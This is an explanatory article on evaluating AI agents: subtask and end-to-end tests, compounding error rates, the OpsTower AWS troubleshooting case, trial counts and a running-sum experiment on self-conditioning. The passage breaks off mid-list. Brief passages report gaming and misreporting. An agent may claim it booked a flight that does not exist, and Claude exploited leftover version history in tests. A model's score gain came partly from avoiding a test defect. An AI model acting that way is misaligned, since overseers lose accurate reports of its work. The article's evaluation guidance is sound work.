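# Evaluating Whether an AI Agent Is Fit for a Task: Subtask Tests, Failure Modes and Compounding Errors

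## What it means for an AI agent to be fit for a task

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, usually through software tools, with limited human supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model reads the situation as text and picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks again, until it delivers an answer or runs out of turns. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, help engineers sort software incidents and assist sales staff with customer care. Before such an agent starts work, someone has to judge whether it is fit for the job.

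Fitness for a task is harder to judge in an agent than in a calculator or a chatbot. A program that computes sales tax always gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot may give a wrong answer, but it is a single error that the reader may notice. An agent behaves somewhat differently from run to run, and when it makes a mistake in the middle of a job, its next steps build on that mistake.

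### An example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an agent. A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, confirms the customer's identity, reads the shop's returns policy, decides whether the policy covers the case, works out the amount, instructs the payment system to send it, and writes a confirmation.

A *step* here is a single action or change of state, such as one database lookup, one calculation or one call to the payment system. A *subtask* is a part of the job, made of one or more steps, that a tester can check by itself. Deciding whether the policy covers a broken lamp is a subtask, and it may take several steps if the agent has to search for the right clause. The *trajectory* is the complete record of one run, with every message, tool call and result in order. The *scaffold* is the software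 around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A model's high score in another company's scaffold is therefore only indirect evidence about the shop's agent.

Several parties affect the result. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, distinguishes three. The *model developer* trains the model, which broadly determines what it can do. The *system deployer* builds and operates the larger system, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The *user* starts a particular run and gives it its goal. In the example, an AI company is the developer, the shop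 is the deployer and the customer is the user. One company can hold two of these roles or share one with another company. When an outside firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer role with that firm.

The division matters because no one party knows everything needed to judge the agent's fitness. The developer knows the model but not the shop's returns policy, the shop knows its policy and its customers, and the customer knows only about her own lamp. The World Economic Forum (2025) therefore advises developers and adopters to evaluate agents together. Blame is just as hard to assign, because each party can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have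 trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the authority to spend, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

### The 2023 definition of suitability

Shavit and colleagues ask either the deployer or the user to assess an agent before relying on it. They consider an agent suitable for a use if it can "execute the intended task reliably across the range of expected deployment conditions". The one exception is when little is at stake and nobody needs reliability, in which case the interface only has to give users the right expectations.

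Under this definition, an agent is fit for a particular task under particular conditions. The refund agent may be fit to handle single-item orders paid for by card but unfit to handle orders paid for partly with a gift voucher. The shop has to assess the agent under all the conditions it expects, including angry customers, missing order numbers and messages that arrive while the payment system is down.

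Pan and colleagues use the standard engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent may succeed on average and still be unreliable in rare but important cases, which firms under pressure from their rivals may miss or ignore. Their example is a coding system that writes new features quickly but occasionally introduces a serious security flaw. A refund agent would have the same problem if it handled 98% of requests correctly but the other 2% were large payments to fraudsters.

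### How a deployer could establish it

According to the white paper, an agent may have to take many correct actions in a row to succeed at a task. Even if each action rarely fails, the risk can compound until a failure somewhere in the sequence is likely.

One remedy is to test the subtasks separately, as an early deployer of a troubleshooting agent for Amazon's cloud service did. A *subtask test* is like a unit test in software engineering, which checks one function of a program in isolation. The shop might collect 200 old complaints with known correct outcomes, give the agent each complaint with the matching order and policy, and count its correct decisions. Such tests are easy to repeat, and when one fails, the shop knows which part to fix.

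If listing every subtask of a complicated job is too difficult, Shavit and colleagues suggest giving priority to the agent's high-risk actions, such as financial transactions. The shop would test the payment call before the greeting. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a later document for product teams, suggests identifying high-risk actions by rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its effects can be reversed, what permissions it needs and how much money it can move.

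Developers do not always focus their testing on what is most uncertain. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a study of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications in which tools and workflows received over 70% of the testing effort, while the model's own planning received under 5%. A shop that followed this pattern would thoroughly test its agent's connection to the payment system but barely test how the agent decides who deserves a refund. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks concentrate on basic functions and on constraining high-risk actions, though the protection against those actions was only partial.

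Even an agent that passes every subtask test may still chain the subtasks together badly. In a subtask test, the tester supplies a correct input, whereas in a live run each subtask receives whatever the previous one produced. Say the customer bought the same lamp twice, and the lookup returns the older order. The agent then applies the returns policy correctly to that order, finds that the return period has expired, and refuses the refund. Its only error was in the lookup, which passes its test on ordinary orders. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that agents often fail the composed task even when they carry out the large majority of individual tool calls correctly.

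An agent's fitness is also hard to judge because the real world presents many rare situations that are hard to define or foresee, which Shavit and colleagues call a long tail. Some arise only when the agent deals with people or other agents. For example, a customer may send her own AI assistant to argue for the refund, which the shop may never have thought to test. In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues compare this problem to the one faced by makers of self-driving cars, whose deployment slowed significantly because engineers found it hard to evaluate reliability under conditions they had not anticipated.

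Shavit and colleagues therefore conclude that there are "few better solutions" than to evaluate the agent end to end, in conditions as close as possible to deployment, whether simulated or real. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole agent on the whole task. Anthropic outlines one for a refund agent, which has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. At the end, the test checks that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", and a second language model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The check on the final state is important because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

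An end-to-end test catches errors that arise when subtasks are chained together, because each subtask gets its real input. It is less effective at catching rare problems, because testers can simulate only situations that somebody has thought of, and even a trial with real customers covers only a sample of cases. A hundred successful runs in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. When a run fails, somebody has to search the trajectory for the cause, which a subtask test would have located at once. A careful deployer therefore has reason to use both kinds of test.

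Until people can evaluate agents well, deployers and users may have to rely more on other safeguards, above all human approval for high-stakes actions. OpenAI's later guide, for example, recommends human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown. But Shavit and colleagues note that the person approving needs enough context to understand the action, and that approval can become a formality when someone must approve many actions quickly and gives little thought to each.

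Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 74% relied on people to check the agent's outputs, and 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 15 of the 20 projects they studied through interviews, the team had no set of test tasks with known answers. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and agents have improved a good deal since, so the percentages reflect practice in 2025 rather than what agents can do now.

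The 2023 white paper reports no experiments on any of these points. It appeared when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, and Shavit and colleagues described agent evaluation as a nascent field "with more questions than answers". They left open how much evaluation is sufficient, which failures no test can reveal in advance, and how to test an agent and its user together. About two years later, Anthropic still called the field nascent. The paper's argument is best read as a set of plausible claims, most of which researchers have since been able to test.

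### The simplest model of compounding

The claim that rare errors compound has a simple mathematical form. Let a task consist of n steps, all of them necessary, and let p be the probability that the agent gets any one step right. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

success = p^n.

For the refund agent, with seven steps and 99% accuracy on each, this gives 0.99^7, or 93%. A shop with a thousand requests a day would mishandle about 68 of them. Longer tasks fare much worse:

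| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail more often than it succeeds on a task that requires 100 correct steps. To complete that task 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

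Solving the same formula for n gives the length of task the agent can complete at a chosen success rate s: n = ln s / ln p, which is close to −ln s / (1 − p) when accuracy is high. The feasible length is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the agent can complete tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that a gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a single step may matter a great deal over a long task.

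All of this assumes that every step has the same chance of success, independently of the others, and that the agent never repairs an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula "only a baseline" because real agents can violate both assumptions.

The assumption that every step has the same chance of success matters less than the assumption that the steps are independent. Looking up an order is easier than interpreting a returns policy, but if the chances differ, one can multiply the different values together. (The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* indicate that the chances may also change during a run.) Suppose each step of the seven-step refund fails on 1% of requests, with no repairs. If all seven steps fail on the same 1%, such as requests from customers with two accounts, the agent completes 99% of requests. If each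 step fails on a different 1%, it completes 93%. That gap is tolerable, but with a hundred steps of the same accuracy, the agent could complete anywhere from 99% of requests to none, and a deployer can only find out where it falls in that range by running the steps together.

An agent's ability to repair errors can matter as much as how rarely it makes them. If a payment call returns an error message, for example, the agent may notice a mistyped order number and try again without the customer ever learning of it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irrecoverably failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid final failure over 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing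 a contaminated run, about 60% do, even though it makes new errors at the same rate. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the benefit of repair is a reason for a deployer to consider having a person check the work every ten steps. If each step is 99% accurate, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time, and a reviewer who catches the remaining errors lets the next ten begin from a clean state.

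*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to simulated web services, both as single subtasks and as chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying the subtask pass rates, as the formula does, predicted 41% success on chains of 20, and the models achieved 74%, excluding chains from two groups in which no model passed the longest tasks. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain can pass even if the agent skipped an intermediate result that no later step needed. Part of it probably reflects dependence between steps, because a model that copes with the early subtasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones. A deployer would therefore have underestimated these agents' success on long chains by multiplying the subtask scores, and overestimated it by relying on the 93% alone.

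## Testing subtasks separately: an AWS troubleshooting agent

The early deployer whom Shavit and colleagues cite as an example was building OpsTower.ai, an agent for troubleshooting incidents on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud business that rents servers, storage and databases to companies. In 2023, while preparing to turn the agent into a product, the developer posted *Evaluating AI Agents* on OpenAI's developer forum, describing how the testing worked and where it fell short. The post differs from OpenAI's summary of it in ways that matter to anyone who wants to copy the method.

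### Forty questions

The agent answered questions about a company's AWS account. To do this, GPT-4 wrote a short program that used AWS's software development kit, a library of commands for controlling AWS services, and the scaffold ran it. If the program crashed, the scaffold generally repeated the prompt with details of the error.

The developer wrote 40 questions of three kinds. About 25 (63%) required gathering information, such as listing the names of the rented servers. Ten (25%) required calculations, such as the average processor use of each server. The remaining five or so (12%) required reasoning, such as judging whether one server was doing significantly more work than the others. The developer got the correct answers by running each question through the agent, checking the result and fixing the code where it was wrong.

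A simple text comparison could not grade the answers, because a correct answer can take many forms and live figures change after the answer key is written. GPT-4 therefore compared each answer with the key and returned "true" or "false", with an explanation for each "false". A person then read the answers marked false, sorted them by cause and picked out any that GPT-4 had rejected by mistake.

With GPT-4, the agent scored over 90% and took less than a minute per question. With the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, it called functions that did not exist and invented facts, and the developer ruled that model out. Both models are long outdated, so the scores are only of historical interest, but someone designing a test today could make the same mistakes.

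The failures clustered in a few questions. The agent was right more than 90% of the time on 80% of the questions, but only 33% of the time on two of them. One of these two asked for the size of the largest stored file in megabytes. The agent's program kept the largest size so far in megabytes but compared it with the next file's size in bytes. If the first file is 500 megabytes, the program stores the number 500. If the next is a 2,000-byte note, the program treats it as larger because 2,000 is greater than 500. The same error makes nearly every file seem larger than the one before it, so the program reports the size of the last file.

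The other question asked whether any Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand, had run for over 30 seconds in the past day. AWS records these durations in milliseconds, but the agent treated them as seconds, so it counted a 45-millisecond run as 45 seconds. On a third question, about database capacity, the agent struggled to pick the right measurement and scored 67%.

The agent recovered from most errors that produced a message, such as a wrongly guessed command name. With a wrong unit, the program runs without an error message and returns a plausible number, so nothing prompts the agent to try again. The developer traced most wrong answers to poor knowledge of AWS's software kit and proposed giving the agent a searchable list of measurements with their units. This fix would take little work, and the developer found it by reading the failures one by one. The overall score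 of 90% would not have revealed it, or shown a customer who asks about slow functions every morning that the answer would usually be wrong.

### How the account differs from OpenAI's summary

According to Shavit and colleagues, the deployer split the agent's work into three subtasks, information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and created separate evaluations for each. In the developer's own account, these were three kinds of question, and the whole agent answered every question from start to finish. For example, to report the average processor use of each server, the agent had to list the servers, fetch the right measurement for each and then calculate the averages. The reasoning questions usually combined information gathering with calculation.

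The developer had therefore run 40 short end-to-end tests and labelled them by type. If the agent gets a calculation question wrong, the label does not show whether the lookup or the arithmetic failed. A deployer also cannot multiply the three category scores to predict success on a longer job, as in the p^n model, because each calculation score already includes the risk of a failed lookup. To separate the subtasks, the developer would have had to give the agent a correct table of measurements and test only the averaging, then give it correct averages and test only the conclusion.

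An agent can also get a high overall score on the 40 questions while being weak in one category. One that failed three of the five reasoning questions and passed everything else would still score 92.5%.

In September 2023 the developer published results on three separate sets of questions in the *DevOps AI Assistant Open Leaderboard*, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. OpsTower scored 92% on questions about AWS services, 89% on performance measurements and 91% on billing. The sets divided the work by subject rather than by subtask. The developer had also improved the grading by replacing stored answers with programs, already checked by a person, that fetched the current figures from the account during the test.

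OpsTower was meant to troubleshoot incidents, but none of the 40 questions contained one. The developer recognised that the agent was not ready for more advanced work and recommended using it to retrieve information and do calculations while human engineers handled complex problems. The results support that narrower use, at least in an AWS account like the one tested.

Amazon's engineers test their own troubleshooting agent, announced in 2025, on simulated incidents. In an example from AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product*, they build an application from several connected services and release a code change that removes its permission to save files. An alarm goes off, and the agent passes if it identifies the faulty release and traces the failure through the services to the missing permission. On a promotional page, AWS quotes a customer who credits the agent with 84% accuracy but does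 not define accuracy. Finding the cause of an incident is also much harder than looking up a server's name, so the figure doesn't show that agents have got worse since OpsTower.

### Wrong answers that passed

The developer checked all the OpsTower answers that GPT-4 had marked false, but only a sample of those it had marked true. This review can raise the score by finding correct answers that GPT-4 rejected, but it will rarely lower it. The developer found no errors in the sample and stopped there because checking took so long. If the sample had contained 20 answers, for example, finding no errors would still have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with nearly 14% of the accepted answers being wrong.

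Checking more answers would not have solved the whole problem, because faulty logic can produce a correct answer. The developer gives the example of asking how many storage folders have a certain kind of audit log switched on. If the account has no folders, a program that checks for the wrong kind of log still correctly returns zero. Similarly, the program that confuses milliseconds with seconds correctly answers "yes" to the question about slow functions when one function ran for 40 seconds, but it also wrongly answers "yes" when none ran for longer than half a second.

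The developer tested on a single account, so any faulty program that happened to work on that account would have passed. The answer key could also have let errors through, because it began as the agent's own output. If the developer had missed a unit error while checking the key, GPT-4 would have marked the agent correct for repeating it.

### Designing a test for one subtask

To avoid these problems, a tester has to decide in advance what the agent receives, which tools it may use, what state the system is in and what counts as a pass. The table gives these details for a lookup and for an action that changes the system.

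| | Checking for slow functions | Restoring a missing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question, the account and the time of the request | A correct diagnosis that names the service and the permission it has lost |
| Permitted tools | Read-only access to measurements | Reading all permissions, changing those of the named service |
| Starting state | A fresh account whose slowest function ran for 29 seconds | A fresh account from which the tester has removed one permission |
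| Pass condition | The agent answers "no" after querying durations for the correct 24 hours | The service can save files again and no other permission has changed |

The 29-second function catches an agent that confuses the units, since such an agent reads 29,000 seconds and answers "yes". A second case, with a function that ran for 31 seconds, catches an agent that always answers "no". Anthropic recommends pairing cases this way, because a team that tests only whether an agent acts when it should may end up with one that always acts. For the permission test, the matching case is a false alarm in which nothing is missing and the agent should change nothing.

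The pass condition has to be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Anthropic also suggests writing a reference solution that passes, to show that the task is solvable and the grader works. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. A test of calculations should therefore state how much rounding it accepts.

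The pass condition for an action should cover side effects as well as the intended result. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) mentions agents that skip a required step or leave extra files behind. A check on the main result alone could miss both problems.

Setting up the starting state is usually the most work. In July, AWS (2026) released aws-bench, a public benchmark in which each case combines a request, a defined set of cloud resources and a correct answer. InfoQ's *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks* (2026) explains that the software sets up these resources in disposable AWS accounts and gives the agent credentials with limited permissions. Afterwards, either a language model grades the answer or a program inspects the live account. AWS warns that leftovers from an earlier run can cause false passes or random failures. In the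 permission test, for example, a second agent would pass without doing anything if the first agent's repair were still in place. Anthropic saw a related problem in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from previous attempts.

AWS had published no baseline scores for aws-bench by August 2026, so deployers cannot yet use it to see how a typical agent performs. But they can add their own scenarios to it.

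A first set of tests can be small. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. In OpenAI's *Build Hour*, a 2025 product demonstration, a presenter suggests 10 to 20 examples and argues that 50 representative ones are more useful than a thousand model-generated ones. Sets of this size can reveal common faults, such as confusing units, but they can't show that a fault is rare.

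### Testing the hand-over between subtasks

The presenter recommends testing each component by itself and then the whole agent, and says an agent is "only as good as its weakest link". That is too optimistic for a long chain of components, because the failures of all of them compound.

Subtasks may also fail when combined, even if each passes its own test. Suppose the lookup returns 45,000 without a unit, and the next subtask reads it as seconds. Both could pass their own tests if the lookup's test expected milliseconds and the calculation's test supplied seconds. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists tool results with ambiguous labels among the cases to test, such as an order number labelled "on". A deployer can prevent many of these errors by specifying the format in which subtasks pass data to each other. For a measurement, the format might include the value, its unit, the period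 it covers and the server it belongs to.

The tester can then give the receiving subtask three kinds of input: a correct one, several real ones from earlier runs and some that are deliberately damaged. If a damaged input is missing its unit, the agent should look it up or ask rather than guess. The real inputs should come from more than one run because results can vary. When Amazon's engineers ran one component of their troubleshooting agent seven times on the same incident, it found four of the six relevant signals and one irrelevant signal in one run, and five of the six and no irrelevant signals in another.

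Amazon's engineers also built a tool that loads the conversation from a failed run up to a chosen point and lets the agent continue from there. The next subtask receives the same input as in the failed run, including any earlier mistakes. A developer can change the instructions and repeat that subtask without waiting for the whole investigation to run again.

Some agents pass work to more specialised agents, and their choice of recipient needs a test too. In OpenAI's example, a customer asks about an order and then about a new product. The orders agent should hand the conversation back so that it can go to the sales agent. If an agent misreads the customer's intent, even a flawless specialist will work on the wrong problem. AWS's *Evaluating AI agents* describes how Amazon tests this choice in customer service, using anonymised past queries whose correct intent is known.

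### Grading tool calls, records and answers

OpenAI recommends checking whether the agent chose the right tool and supplied the right arguments for each tool call. An agent that looks up the wrong order number has chosen the right tool with the wrong argument. For the question about slow functions, the arguments would include the measurement, the account and the 24-hour period. Ordinary software can check all of these. AWS also counts how often calls fail and how often the agent makes a series of calls in the correct order.

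Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of calls, because agents often find valid routes that the tester did not foresee, and generally prefers to grade the result. Amazon's engineers are stricter with their troubleshooting agent, which has to reach the right cause through correct reasoning and with the right evidence. This is partly because the tasks differ. A tester can check whether an agent restored a permission by inspecting the account afterwards. But when an agent only answers a question, the account doesn't change, and the tester can't tell a lucky guess from a sound investigation by the answer alone. For lookups, the tester should therefore either check the evidence or, as with the 29-second function, arrange the starting state so that the likely mistakes give wrong answers. The test should also enforce the order of steps where it affects safety, as when an agent must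 verify a customer's identity before paying a refund.

Checking the evidence means scoring or labeling the trajectory, as OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes. A tester might read a few trajectories, notice that the agent sometimes queries the wrong time period, and have a model check thousands of others for the same mistake.

A model used as a grader also needs testing. OpenAI reports that strong models agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. That may be accurate enough to compare two styles of answer, but it is far too inaccurate to measure rare errors. Suppose an agent fails 0.2% of the time, and the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. In 1,400 trials, the agent would fail about three times, and the grader would reject about 14 correct answers. Anthropic therefore recommends grading with ordinary software wherever possible.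 Where a model is necessary, Anthropic suggests comparing the model's grades with those of experts and allowing the model to answer "unknown".

The simplest improvement to OpsTower's human review is to read a random sample of the accepted answers as well as all the rejected ones. If 5 out of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the tester can lower the score accordingly. People should also read the records behind any surprising result. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic in which a newer model, working as a data analyst, scored nine points higher than its predecessor. According to the records, the newer model limited the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

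Deployers should keep their test cases in a form they can move to another evaluation platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 30 November 2026 for OpenAI's evaluation platform. A deployer whose model is retired has to repeat the tests on the replacement model.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent passes all of n trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this is p^n. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%, so the lowest success rate still compatible with the result is

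p = 0.05^(1/n).

For five passes in five trials, this gives 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. The tester has shown only that the agent succeeds more than 55% of the time. OpsTower's set had about five reasoning questions, so even a perfect score on a single run would have shown no more than that.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q, the tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) trials without a failure, or about 3/q when q is small.

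| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.21% | about 1,420 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The row for 0.21% corresponds to a job of 50 steps that should succeed 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently and the agent repairs nothing, each step has to succeed with probability 0.9^(1/50), or 99.79%. If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises from about 1,420 to about 2,250. Even an agent that fails only 0.1% of the time, less than half the permitted rate, has a 24% chance of completing 1,420 trials without a failure.

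An end-to-end test can demonstrate the same 90% success rate with 29 runs if none of them fail. Those runs contain 1,450 steps, so the agent does about the same amount of work, but the tester doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent. If the job has ten different kinds of step, testing each kind separately to the same standard takes over 14,000 trials. Subtask tests are therefore a poor way to prove that a whole job will succeed, and are better suited to finding faults and testing one dangerous action many times.

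End-to-end runs can be slow, however. Amazon's engineers describe scenarios that take 20 minutes to set up and another 10 to 20 minutes to investigate. At that pace, 29 consecutive runs would take between 14 and 20 hours. The engineers save time by keeping the simulated application running between tests and by testing components separately.

All these figures assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet. Running OpsTower's 40 questions 36 times each would give 1,440 trials but still cover only 40 situations. An agent that never confuses units on those questions might still confuse them on others. The trials have to vary as real requests do, including in account size, question wording and data units.

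Because the number of trials needed grows so quickly, a deployer should use its trials first on actions that nobody can undo. OpsTower's questions were all requests for information, but AWS's software kit also contains commands that delete data. Before letting an agent delete a database, a deployer might want to show that it picks the wrong one less than once in 1,000 attempts, which takes 2,995 successful trials in disposable accounts. Showing a rate below once in 10,000 would take about 30,000. At some point it is easier to withhold the permission, or to have the scaffold block every deletion until a person approves it. Ordinary software can enforce such a block the same way every time, so the deployer can verify it with a few checks of each route the agent could use to delete something.

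## Errors over many steps: the running-sum experiment

The trial counts in the previous section assume that a step is as likely to succeed late in a run as it is when tested alone. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (posted in September 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). They gave language models a task so simple that nearly all of them could do a single step, then counted how many steps each model could do in a row.

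### The horizon formula

The researchers begin with the p^n model described earlier, which gives the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln s / ln p.

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. At a success rate of 50%, raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a related *time horizon* in human working time.

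A weaker model would gain much less from the same improvement. Going from 90% to 90.9% accuracy adds less than one step. When accuracy is high, the slope of H is close to 0.693 / (1 − p)², so the same small increase in accuracy adds about a hundred times as many steps when the error rate is ten times lower.

The "illusion" of the title is that progress would appear to slow on a chart of single-step accuracy while the length of task the model could complete kept doubling. Doubling the horizon from 69 steps takes a gain of half a percentage point in single-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%. The next doubling takes a quarter of a point, and the one after that an eighth.

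Deployers usually want more than a 50% chance of success, which shortens the horizon. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model can do only about ten steps if the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time.

### Separating execution from planning

An agent asked to book a flight has to decide what to compare, such as departure times, baggage allowances and reviews, and in what order. This is *planning*. Making those comparisons correctly is *execution*. If the agent books a bad flight, the tester can't easily tell whether it planned poorly, lacked some fact or made a mistake in execution.

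In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues concluded from failures on longer puzzles that reasoning models only appear to think. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, which suggested a problem with execution.

The experiment tests only execution, because it gives the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. At the start, the model receives the knowledge as a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, along with some worked examples. The plan is a sequence of words, which the experimenters name one per turn. The model has to look up each word's number, add it to a running total that starts at zero, and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

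The researchers scored the replies in two ways. *Task accuracy* at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the model replies 58 instead of 57 after "coach", and then −6 after "doubt". The run has failed, but the last turn counts as correct because −6 is 64 less than 58.

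### Near-perfect first steps, short runs

The main test covered models from two openly available families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. By the horizon formula, reaching 50% in 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn.

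The first turn is the easiest, because the total is still zero and the model only has to repeat the number it looks up. But the models could also add. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, accuracy stayed nearly perfect over long sequences. When they supplied each number and asked the model only to add it to its own previous total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell faster when the model also had to look up the number. They concluded that the main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else.

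A tester who tested lookup and addition separately would have passed these models. The p^n formula would not have corrected the mistake, because the accuracies from the two tests would have been too high.

The researchers counted badly formatted replies as errors. They put these at around 10%, with a higher figure for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote the whole calculation, such as "39 + 51 = 90", when the instructions allowed only the total. They did not consider formatting the main reason for the decline.

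Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge. The benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, but the researchers tested at most four sizes in each family, so they did not try to derive a general law.

### Why accuracy fell during a run

Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on, even though it doesn't penalise a model for inheriting a wrong total. One possible cause was that the conversation was getting longer, since language models tend to become less reliable with long texts. Another was that the conversation contained more and more of the model's own mistakes.

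Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, a drop in accuracy since the first turn points to the length of the conversation. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors caused the additional drop, because the length has stayed the same.

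Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors. They call the effect of the errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it occurs because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few correct examples. The experiment does not test this explanation.

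Using larger models solved only the problem of length. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error in a run, because until then the history contains no errors. It therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in most runs by turn 15, and it doesn't shorten the horizon of a task that a single error ruins. When work continues after an error, though, self-conditioning leads to more errors. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100 separate refunds in one conversation, with an error rate of 1% until its first mistake and 5% after that. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 37%, the same as without self-conditioning, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5.

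Other researchers have since found that planted mistakes also lower accuracy outside arithmetic. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems after inserting five turns in which the model appeared to have given a wrong solution. Accuracy fell by 36% on average. In three small open models answering multiple-choice questions, it fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. These models faced the same question each time with their supposed earlier answer in view, which encouraged repeating the mistake more than the running sum does, because every turn there calls for a new total.

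A model can also carry a wrong value forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and number each record as it went. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's replies by 10, and the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, Serval also put a reminder of the last correct number before every later message, and the model returned to the right count within two steps each time. A deployer can do the same by having the scaffold store important values and repeat them to the model, provided the stored values are correct.

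### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their *thinking* mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train such models with rewards for correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may treat each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

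Asking an ordinary model to think step by step was not enough. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they had a history of written-out reasoning with planted errors, though the researchers warn that such a history is hard to construct fairly. They also tried three other remedies:

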